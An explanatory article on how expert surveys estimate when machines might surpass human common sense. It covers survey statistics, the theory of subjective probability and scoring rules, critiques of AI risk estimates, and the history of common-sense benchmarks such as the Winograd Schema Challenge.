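# How experts estimate the chance that computers could surpass human common sense, and what the estimates mean

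## Asking experts how likely a future machine ability is

Expert opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) often reaches the public as one percentage attached to one ability. An invented example is "There is a 60% chance that computers could surpass human common sense." Real figures of this kind come from surveys in which researchers ask specialists when they expect machines to reach a stated ability, or how probable they think it is by a given year. The practice goes back to the 1960s and has grown large. The best-known series, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016, has collected more than 5,000 responses.

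Readers can't tell exactly what was predicted from a sentence like "There is a 60% chance that computers could surpass human common sense." Common sense might mean knowing that a dropped glass will probably break, or sensing that a joke will go down badly at a funeral, and a machine could manage one long before the other. "Surpass" might mean doing better than a typical adult or better than the most sensible adult, which is harder. The sentence also gives no date, though 60% by 2030 and 60% by 2100 are very different claims. "Could" may refer to a machine that exists or to one that somebody would be able to build. The number itself might be one professor's hunch or the median answer of two thousand researchers. Whoever writes a questionnaire has to settle at least some of these points, but people usually quote the percentage without them.

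### Why ask experts at all

A survey that asks experts how likely machines are to overtake human common sense collects subjective probabilities, also called credences. A credence is a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how strongly a person believes something. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there are no past cases to count for machines overtaking human common sense, which will happen only once, if at all.

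Gordon and Helmer (1964) set out the usual defence of collecting such numbers in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They argued that governments plan ten to fifty years ahead whether or not anyone can forecast that far. Tested theories do not cover such long periods, so planners rely on intuition. It is therefore better to gather intuition systematically, from people who know the subject, than to rely on casual guesses. Gordon and Helmer meant this as a stopgap until somebody had a proper predictive theory.

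Sixty years later, the stopgap is still in use. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, makes much the same case in the organization's *FAQ* on its surveys. She argues that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. Grace adds that even if the forecasts are poor, a survey is evidence of what researchers believe. If somebody claims that nobody working in AI worries about its dangers, a survey can show that claim to be false, whether or not the worried researchers are right.

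The first argument is a reason to prefer a recorded guess to a hidden one, which seems correct, but it is no reason to think that people who build AI systems are good at predicting when future inventions will arrive, which is a different skill. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and would treat them as rough estimates. Gordon and Helmer listed insufficient reliability among the objections to their own method, and replied that less systematic uses of intuition generally have the same faults to a greater degree.

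Expert surveys are one of several ways to forecast AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them alongside prediction markets, scenario analysis and models that project from trends in computing power. Trend methods need a quantity to project, however, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, study researchers' beliefs partly because some aspects of progress are hard to quantify. Common sense is a very clear example, so anyone who wants a numerical forecast for it will probably have to ask people.

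### Medians, quartiles and curves

Elicitation is the procedure by which somebody asks for a person's probabilities and records them. A milestone is a stated AI ability whose arrival date or probability the respondents estimate. Suppose the milestone is "a machine surpasses human common sense", and five imaginary researchers each name the year by which they give it an even chance:

2029, 2032, 2040, 2055, 2100

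The median is the middle answer, 2040, since two researchers named earlier years and two named later ones. The quartiles separate the lowest and highest quarters of the answers from the middle half. Five answers can't be divided exactly into quarters, so a common convention takes the second and fourth, here 2032 and 2055. The gap between the quartiles shows how much the middle half of the group disagrees. Gordon and Helmer summarised their panels' answers this way. In an early round, the median year by which panellists gave reliable weather forecasts an even chance was 1975, with quartiles at 1972 and 1988.

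Surveys tend to report the median rather than the average because a few very late answers can raise the average by many years. The average of the five years above is 2051. If the last researcher says 2500 instead of 2100, the average jumps to 2131 while the median stays at 2040. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, allowed even later answers, letting respondents pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Nobody could answer earlier than the present, so the extreme answers were all late ones.

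A share of respondents can also be mistaken for a probability. Three of the five researchers, or 60%, named 2040 or an earlier year. A careless reader could summarize this as "a 60% chance by 2040", although the researcher in the middle gives only a 50% chance by that year, and the last one presumably gives a much lower one. Some of the older polls report only shares. Respondents picked a time span, but nobody recorded how sure they were, so their probabilities can't be calculated afterwards.

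A survey has to ask for more than one point to show how sure somebody is. Say the third researcher gives the milestone a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. A curve through these points, with years along the bottom and probability up the side, is called a cumulative distribution. It gives the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. Zhang and colleagues discarded twelve responses that broke this rule.

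Two kinds of question produce such points. A fixed-years question gives a year and asks for the probability, and a fixed-probabilities question gives a probability and asks for the year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked half of the respondents for the probability in 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half for the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

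On the third researcher's curve, 60% falls somewhere between 2040 and 2070. The invented sentence gives a probability but no year, so it doesn't identify a point on any curve. It could also mean a 60% chance that machines ever surpass human common sense, in which case the curve levels off at 60% and the other 40% is the probability that they never do.

### The main surveys

RAND's study covered science, population, automation, space, war and weapons, and machine abilities were a small part of it. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) wrote that the earliest survey he could find about human-level machines was from 1972, and that he knew of no other until 2005. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the 1972 survey's results in 1973 but said almost nothing about its method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether he ran it.

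Several small polls followed, often at conferences. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed participants at a 2009 meeting on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field that aims to build broadly capable machines. The respondents were mostly active AI researchers, though Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a summary for magazine readers, also list a software patent attorney among them. Müller and Bostrom then surveyed four groups, including the hundred most-cited AI authors. AI Impacts later surveyed a much larger population, researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and has since repeated nearly the same questions. Its latest published round is in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

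*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the first full report on a different design, in which a panel answers new questions every month. The panel includes experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

| Year | Organiser | Respondents | Event asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
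| 1964 | RAND: Gordon and Helmer | 82, across six panels | Many developments, among them a machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests |
| 1972 | Uncertain; Michie reported it in 1973 | 67 | Computing systems with intelligence at adult human level |
| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | 21 | Passing as human in conversation (the Turing test); solving problems like a third-grade pupil; Nobel-quality science; superhuman intelligence |
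| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | A machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | Unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers; machines that could do the same for every occupation; separate tasks |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 296 new, 49 matched from 2016 | For the new group, machines collectively doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them |
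| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | As in 2016, with small changes |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | As in 2016, with 39 separate tasks |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | Nearly as in 2023 |
| From 2025 | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | Standing panel, asked monthly | Changing questions on AI's abilities, adoption and effects |

In some of these surveys, each forecast comes from fewer people than the total number of respondents suggests. RAND's 82 people sat on six separate panels, and each panel returned an average of 14 or 15 questionnaires per round, so any one forecast rests on about that many people. AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of questions. Of the 2,778 people in 2023, 1,714 answered the question about every task, 774 answered the one about every occupation, and around 250 answered the question about any single task. Random selection keeps the smaller groups representative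 of the larger one, but a headline that credits a figure to "2,778 researchers" usually overstates how many of them gave it.

### What the questions name instead of common sense

None of the events in the table is about common sense. The term is also absent from the published lists of RAND's science and automation panels, which together contain 56 items, some as far-fetched as the use of telepathy in communications. The item about IQ tests is the closest, and it counts a machine as comprehending a test if the machine can respond to the printed questions.

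Most of the later surveys ask about jobs, tasks or "human-level" intelligence. Müller and Bostrom chose jobs because they found "human-level intelligence" elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They also wanted a term that wasn't already associated with one camp in the field, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert still replied that they couldn't say what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should also have specified what "most" meant, since most professions are not the same as the professions most people work in.

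AI Impacts kept the name HLMI but changed its meaning from machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human to machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This report uses the stricter meaning from here on. AI Impacts calls the corresponding event for occupations "full automation of labour". Zhang and colleagues used HLMI for both the strict event and their own 90% version. Readers who see "HLMI" in a headline therefore can't know which event the respondents had in mind. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some, but far from all, of the disagreement among forecasts of general AI.

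Even careful readers can misread survey questions. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the question in AI Impacts' survey requires only that machines *could be built* to do each occupation better and more cheaply, even if nobody has built or bought one.

The monthly panel's questions come closest to asking about events that an outsider could check. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers topics such as technology companies' valuations and hiring, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. People can agree much more easily on whether a government has restricted a release than on whether a machine has common sense.

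The existing milestones of the third-grade pupil and the Turing test may not be reliable stand-ins for common sense. A child of eight or nine has plenty of common sense, but one expert at the 2009 meeting warned that better language processing might get a machine through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as the child. It could therefore pass without having common sense. Another expert thought the Turing test demanded too much of the wrong thing, because a machine would have to fake human irrationality and emotion as well as be intelligent. A machine with common sense could therefore fail the test.

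HLMI is a little more useful because it at least allows an inference. If "every task" includes all the tasks that call for common sense, HLMI cannot arrive before machines outdo human workers at those tasks. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by a certain year should then give the narrower ability at least a 50% chance by the same year, though their answer to the HLMI question doesn't show how much higher their estimate for that ability is. Not everyone will accept the assumption, either. Someone who thinks of common sense as a kind of understanding, beyond doing tasks well, could expect HLMI and still doubt that the machines have any. The question also excludes aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member.

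## What it means to give a probability for something that happens once

In the 1920s and 1930s, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed that a probability is a person's degree of belief. On this view, a researcher's 60% for an event that can happen only once describes how strongly the researcher expects it, since the number can't be a frequency. A person's degree of belief shows in the risks they would take. Ramsey imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who would know. The surer the traveller already is, the shorter the distance they will walk to ask.

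### Beliefs as betting prices

De Finetti worked with bets. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a machine will surpass human common sense by 2040 should regard €60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays €100 if that happens and nothing otherwise. They would gladly buy the ticket at €50 or sell it at €70. Selling it means taking €70 now and owing €100 if the machine arrives. De Finetti's bettor has to name one price for both buying and selling, as Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) explain in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*. Naming €80 to sound confident would be a mistake, because the other party could then make the bettor pay €80 for a ticket they value at €60.

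De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage conceded in 1962 that nobody is willing to accept every bet the betting theory requires. They treated the scheme as a definition of what belief would be for an idealised person who had thought the matter through. On this view, a survey answer can have a meaning even though nobody offers the respondent a bet. It stands for the price the respondent would name after enough thought, though they may not have done that thinking.

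Betting also gives a reason for beliefs to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a researcher considers three possibilities one at a time and finds each of them fairly plausible:

| When machines first surpass human common sense | Researcher's probability | Fair price of a €100 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 30% | €30 |
| From 2036 to 2050 | 40% | €40 |
| After 2050, or never | 45% | €45 |

The probabilities add up to 115%, so the researcher would spend €115 to buy all three tickets at these prices. Exactly one ticket will pay €100, so the researcher would lose €15 whatever machines turn out to do. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If the probabilities had added up to 85%, the other party would have bought all three tickets from the researcher for €85 and collected €100.

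The rule that a cumulative curve never falls has the same basis. A researcher who says 45% by 2040 but 35% by 2050 would buy a 2040 ticket for €45 and sell a 2050 ticket for €35, which leaves them €10 down. Whenever the 2040 ticket pays them €100, they owe €100 on the 2050 one, so they never recover the €10.

Ordinary people break such rules fairly often. Hudomiet, Kézdi and Willis (2011), in *Stock Market Crash and Expectations of American Households*, analysed answers from a large survey of older Americans. Interviewers asked for the chance that shares would rise over the next year, and then for the chance that they would rise (or fall) by at least a certain amount, such as 20%. Nearly 17% of the pairs of answers contradicted the laws of probability, for instance by rating a large rise as more likely than a rise of any size.

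To avoid a sure loss, a researcher only needs probabilities that are consistent with each other. Someone who gives a 60% chance that computers will surpass human common sense by 2040 and a 40% chance that they won't meets this requirement, and so does someone who gives 3% and 97%. Consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

### Scores and honest answers

A bet needs someone to take the other side, so people who run forecasting competitions usually score forecasts instead. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

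Forecasters do best on this score, by their own lights, when they state what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. They expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Both sides multiply out to p² − 2pq + q. The last term on the right depends only on the belief, so the forecaster can't change it by reporting a different number. The term (p − q)² reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 60%, 0.25 from reporting 50%, 0.33 from reporting 90% and 0.40 from reporting 100%.

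This works because the score squares the error. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.48 for an honest forecast of 60% and only 0.40 for a forecast of 100%, so exaggerating would lower their expected penalty. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true probability. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper, but the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who puts 0% on something that then happens.

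These are expected scores, and a single actual score is very little evidence of how good a forecast was. If the machine arrives by 2040, somebody who said 90% scores 0.01 and beats somebody who said 60%. But if a fair coin lands heads, somebody who gave heads a 90% chance also beats somebody who said 50%, even though 50% was the correct probability.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. A single event either happens or doesn't, so it can't confirm or refute a 60% forecast. It can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If computers surpassed human common sense by 2040, that would be weak evidence for a 60% forecast over a 30% one, because the event would be twice as likely if 60% were right. Someone with good reasons for 30% could still reasonably keep to it.

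Checking calibration requires many forecasts. If a forecaster has given 60% to a hundred unrelated events, about sixty should have happened, and a count of thirty-five would suggest poor calibration. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* contrasts the forecasters studied by Murphy and Winkler, who know how much they know, with the experts studied by Philip Tetlock, whose confidence readers should discount. Telling the two kinds of expert apart requires explicit probabilities and a record of outcomes. Even well-calibrated forecasts may be of little use. In a town where it rains on 60% of days, a forecaster who says 60% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

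### What a survey answer lacks

People who answer surveys about the distant future don't bet on their answers or get scored on them. AI Impacts has paid its respondents $50 each for taking part. A researcher who thinks hard for ten minutes earns no more than one who types the first number that comes to mind, and neither will lose anything in 2060 if the estimate was poor.

Real bets would not easily fix this. At 3% interest, €100 payable in 2060 is worth about €37 in 2026, so even a person certain of winning would pay no more than that for the ticket. The price would then depend as much on interest rates as on what buyers expect of machines. €100 might also have a quite different value in an economy that such machines have transformed.

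Some researchers have tried to avoid waiting for the outcome by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object that the method assumes both that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no better way to predict each other's answers than by seeking the truth. When there is little evidence, the easiest way to match the others may be to copy the last published median.

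A respondent may also have had no opinion until asked for one. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, asked 3,017 American households for economic forecasts and then whether they had held even a rough expectation before the survey. About 60% had one for inflation and only 30% for the central bank's interest rate. In a British experiment on share returns, people without a prior expectation were swayed more by a figure the researchers mentioned in passing. Mentioning a return of 20% rather than 2% raised their forecasts by 4.9 percentage points, and those of the other respondents by 2.6.

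A higher share of German firm managers, 81%, already had a view on inflation. AI researchers answering questions about their own field may be more like these managers, though a question about common sense in 2040 could well be new to many researchers.

### Fifty per cent and "fifty-fifty"

If a coin has landed heads in 5,003 of 10,000 tosses, there are good grounds for saying that the chance of heads on the next toss is about 50%. Someone might also give a 50% chance that machines will have common sense by 2040 because they have no idea. At either estimate, a bet that pays €100 is worth €50. The estimates differ in how much new evidence changes them. Five heads in a row should hardly change the estimate for the coin, while one impressive demonstration might raise the estimate for machines to 80%.

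In surveys of the public, many answers mean "no idea". In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) started from surveys that let people give any number as the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Suspiciously many had answered 50. In two studies, they found that this excess disappeared when respondents had a scale with explicit options. They concluded that some people write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", in the everyday sense of having no idea.

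A later study, *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2000), used a large sample of adolescents and adults. It found more answers of 50% among children, less educated adults and people less at ease with numbers. People also gave this answer more often for events they felt little control over, and less often when asked about a percentage of a population rather than the risk to one person.

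In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. The estimates of people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to age and illness, which ought to affect anyone's chances, so those estimates seem to have been less informative. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned people in a representative Dutch sample to an open question or to one of two visual scales from 0% to 100%. Both scales produced fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than the open question did.

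The survey of older Americans that Hudomiet and colleagues used checked this more directly by asking anyone who answered 50 whether a rise and a fall were about equally likely or whether they were "just unsure". Of the 11,885 people who had given a number, 2,005 said they were just unsure, and excluding them removed the cluster of answers at 50.

An answer of 60% can be as uninformative as one of 50%, so removing the doubtful 50s isn't enough to make the rest trustworthy. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, used an American survey that first asked for the lowest and highest amounts a $1,000 investment might be worth in a year, and then for the chance that it would exceed certain values. Someone who has put the lowest amount at $600 should be nearly certain that it will exceed $500. If they say 50%, they can't have had much of a belief to report. By tests of this kind,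 at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. But the 50s made up at most 70% of all the uninformative answers Gouret could identify, and most of the others were also round numbers.

All these respondents came from the general public. The habit is probably rarer among AI researchers, who are used to numbers, although few can feel much control over when a whole field reaches a goal. Nobody can answer a fixed-probabilities question with "fifty-fifty", because the answer is a year, but a researcher with no idea would still have to give a year, perhaps a round one.

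### Intervals instead of single numbers

People can distinguish ignorance from a well-founded 50% by giving a range of probabilities. The statistician Cedric Smith proposed in 1961 that a bettor might have one price for buying and a higher one for selling. Someone with a lower probability of 53% and an upper probability of 73% would buy a ticket that pays €100 if the event happens for less than €53, sell one for more than €73, and could decline to trade at prices in between. Total ignorance would be a range from 0% to 100%. Theories of this kind are called imprecise probability.

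A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, also from 1961, suggests that many people already think somewhat like this. An urn holds 30 red chips and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on drawing red than black, and most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If black is less likely than red, its probability is below one third, so yellow's is above one third and "red or yellow" is the better bet. The choices make sense for somebody who gives black and yellow a range from zero to two thirds each and picks the bet with the better worst case.

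De Finetti objected that ranges grow when one calculates with them. If a doctor has an 80–95% chance of coming, and a 25–40% chance of curing the patient after arriving, the chance of a cure by the doctor is anywhere from 20% to 38%. He and Savage also found it odd to avoid naming one exact number by naming two. In their view, every person has a definite probability for an event, just as every triangle has a definite area, and an interval only means that somebody hasn't worked it out yet.

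They also tried to show that using a range instead of a single probability loses money. A seller offers 100 tickets priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, each of which pays €100 if an event happens, and another 100 at the same prices that each pay €100 if it doesn't. A buyer with a probability of 63% buys the cheapest 63 tickets for the event and the cheapest 37 against it, and gains €3,581 if it happens or €981 if it doesn't. A buyer with a range of 53–73% buys only the cheapest 53 and 27, and gains €3,491 or €891, which is €90 less in either case.

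Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that no sensible person with a range would buy tickets this way. Each ticket in the middle looks doubtful alone, but the buyer can see that adding them in pairs, one for the event and one against it, raises the total gain whatever happens. Somebody with no opinion at all could buy the cheapest fifty of each kind and make €2,450 for certain. This seems right, so de Finetti's complaint about widening ranges is the more serious one for surveys. Ranges are also harder to score, since the usual proper scoring rules assume that a forecaster has a single number in mind. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, nonetheless urges analysts of catastrophic AI risk to use other ways of expressing uncertainty alongside expert probabilities, because so little evidence supports the probabilities.

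### Do such numbers have any basis?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that governments should disregard some expert probabilities altogether. They are writing about the probability that AI causes human extinction. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models. A bare number is not a justification, so the forecaster has to be able to explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor can see only three possible sources for an explanation: past cases, a theory and the forecaster's own judgement.

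Past cases help in estimating a probability if they form a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to supply a frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing the class always depends partly on intuition, and that some events are more unusual than others. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. People have compared human extinction by AI to the extinction of animals or to the industrial revolution, but neither provides much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

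A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some forecasters rely on a much weaker basis, assuming that a general AI would need about as many computations as a human brain and then making further assumptions about how many that is.

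That leaves judgement, which they regard as guesswork unless cases or theory support it. They cite a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave it 12% or more.

A good track record might still be a reason to trust somebody's judgement, but skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting an alien landing. Very small probabilities are also almost impossible to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. With the Brier score, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

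Much of this is convincing about extinction, but it applies only partly to a 60% chance that machines will gain some ability. Machines have already overtaken people at many things, so there are past cases, though it is debatable which of them resemble common sense. The difficulty with tiny probabilities also goes away in the middle of the scale. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 50% about independent events that really have a 50% chance, about 270 events are enough to give the second forecaster a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. The lack of a theory is still a problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think it reasonable to forecast AI milestones, because success with some milestones is evidence about others, but they insist on an unambiguous outcome, which common sense doesn't yet have. They also say that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present researchers' combined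 numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but dispute whether anyone else has reason to act on them. Their case doesn't challenge de Finetti's account of what a probability is. Hickman, writing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) while working for the forecasting site Metaculus, maintains that such probabilities are useful and can inform policy. Katja Grace's argument that policy rests on guesses anyway is also a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

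In a hypothetical case that illustrates Grace's point, a government could spend €1 billion now on retraining, which would save €5 billion if machines take over a certain kind of work within fifteen years. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of that is above 20%. A government that weighs only these costs and rejects the plan is treating the probability as lower than 20%, so it can't avoid a guess by refusing to estimate. A reader made a similar point about people who distrust the estimates, commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either.

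Grace thinks researchers often guess more accurately than officials, but only a comparison of their guesses with what later happened could show whether they do. Grace grants that researchers disagree so widely that each must be fairly inaccurate on average, although their combined answer could be better.

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on where the threshold for the decision lies. In the retraining case, an estimate of 60% could be 30 points too high and the spending would still be worthwhile, so a rough survey figure might be good enough. An estimate of 25% would leave very little room for error. With extinction, the possible loss is so large that the threshold may be a small fraction of one per cent, and we can't rely on a survey to distinguish 1% from 0.01%. Grace's reply is therefore much stronger for an ability that experts consider roughly as likely as not than for a remote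 catastrophe.

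## What common sense is, and how machines have been tested for it

English speakers use "common sense" to mean several things. Knowing that ice on the front steps is slippery is everyday knowledge, concluding that the postman might fall is a small inference, and putting down salt before leaving for work is sound practical judgement. The term also covers the assumption, which most people would make, that everybody else sees the matter the same way. *Common sense, scientific images, and the aesthetic mode of knowing* quotes the historian Sophia Rosenfeld, who distinguishes only between a basic ability to judge everyday matters and the truisms that all sensible people accept without argument.

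A person can have some of these things without the others. A gambler may know the odds, work out that the lottery will cost them money, and still spend the rent on tickets. A hermit may reason well about ice and have no idea what other people believe. A machine could likewise be better than people at one and bad at another.

### Everyday knowledge and obvious conclusions

AI research on common sense began with inference. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed a program that would solve problems by taking advice. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it knows and what people tell it (quoted in *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition*). A program told about the ice and the postman would work out the danger unprompted. The definition doesn't specify how wide a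 class is sufficient, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether a given program has common sense.

Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher, emphasized knowledge, meaning the things an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. In 1984 Lenat started a project called CYC to write such knowledge down by hand, and planned for it to take ten years. Three decades later the project was still going. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, noted that CYC's public version held 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, but that nobody had published a systematic evaluation, so outsiders couldn't tell how much common sense it contained.

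One of Davis and Marcus's examples shows why a list of facts isn't enough. If you stick a pin into a carrot and pull it out, is the hole in the carrot or in the pin? Spelled out, the reasoning might go like this:

1. The pin is hard, thin and sharp, and the carrot is solid but softer.
2. A hard, sharp object pushes softer material aside as it goes in.
3. A carrot keeps its shape, so the gap stays open when the pin comes out.
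4. The hole is therefore in the carrot.

People rarely notice taking these steps, but they are easy to get wrong in a program because the programmer has to decide how general to make them. A rule about pins and carrots doesn't help with nails and wood, while a rule about all sharp objects gives the wrong answer for a pin in water, where the hole fills at once. According to Davis and Marcus, nobody had a general solution in 2015.

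They saw other obstacles too. Everyday conclusions are usually plausible rather than certain, and many depend on what one person expects another to think. Rare cases are a particular problem. A robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach in a wine glass should not fill the glass and serve it, but hardly any text mentions this, and the robot will seldom need to know it. There are so many rare cases that a system can quickly reach a mediocre level by handling the common ones, then improve more and more slowly.

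Davis and Marcus also complained that the field had essentially no benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that let researchers compare systems. That changed quickly. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) cites a list of common-sense benchmarks, kept by Davis, that had 157 entries by then.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The best-known of these tests is older than Davis and Marcus's review. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two:

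- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The machine gets one sentence of the pair, picked at random, and has to identify which object is too large or too small.

The pairing defeats many simple tricks. A program that always chose the most recently mentioned noun would get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it would score 50% on average, the same as guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs with other giveaways. He ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills can't be pregnant, and a sentence about a fast racing car because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

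With those shortcuts gone, answering seemed to require knowledge of the world. Readers can connect "large" to the trophy because they know that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. Grammar alone doesn't provide that knowledge. Other pairs draw on social knowledge. In one, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education and Charlie acts as though it never happened, so "he" refers to Bob if the word that follows is "hurt" and to Charlie if it is "ungrateful". People score around 95% on these questions.

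Machines did badly at first. At the only competition, in 2016, the organisers began with 60 pronoun questions that lacked the twin-sentence design, and the best of six entries got 58% of them right. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the schemas themselves to 2018, at 57.1%. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5%, and in November another group reached 90.1%. Both groups took language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict words, and trained them further on similar pronoun problems.

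Several people had predicted this. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would lead people to invent clever tricks for one narrow kind of problem without advancing language understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he worked on it.

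Kocijan later wrote the history of the challenge with Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had both helped to create it. They concluded that the test was natural for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately test common sense. They thought their main mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to work out what "it" means, a machine must do the same. They also admitted that the schemas hardly touch on crafts or farming, and that only one deals with what people believe about each other's beliefs.

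Other researchers had found flaws in the questions. Trichelair and colleagues counted 37 of 273 sentences that simple word associations could solve. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and the word "repaired" is associated more with roofs than with trees. This flaw explains little of the final score of 90.1%, however. That score means 246 correct answers, and even if all 37 easy sentences were among them, the system got at least 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. Elazar and colleagues made a more damaging critique, blaming high scores on lenient scoring, subtler clues left in the sentences, and answers that models had picked up from their training text. When they corrected for these, the models they tested scored significantly lower.

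Three much larger tests followed in 2019. Paid crowdworkers wrote WinoGrande's roughly 44,000 pronoun problems, and its makers filtered them to remove giveaways. Kocijan and colleagues consider many of the problems flawed. HellaSwag has 70,000 problems that ask for the most likely continuation of a short description, and CommonsenseQA has 12,247 multiple-choice questions about everyday concepts. *Commonsense Reasoning*, Codesota's online guide to benchmarks, describes HellaSwag as nearly saturated by 2023, meaning the best scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish good models.

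### Tests that models found harder

Newer tests are designed to trick models with questions that look familiar. SimpleBench, which first appeared in 2024, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations, and misleading wording. Its makers keep the questions private so that the answers can't end up in training data. Judging by the standard instructions, which the research group Epoch AI reproduces, a question can have up to six options, so guessing would score far below 50%.

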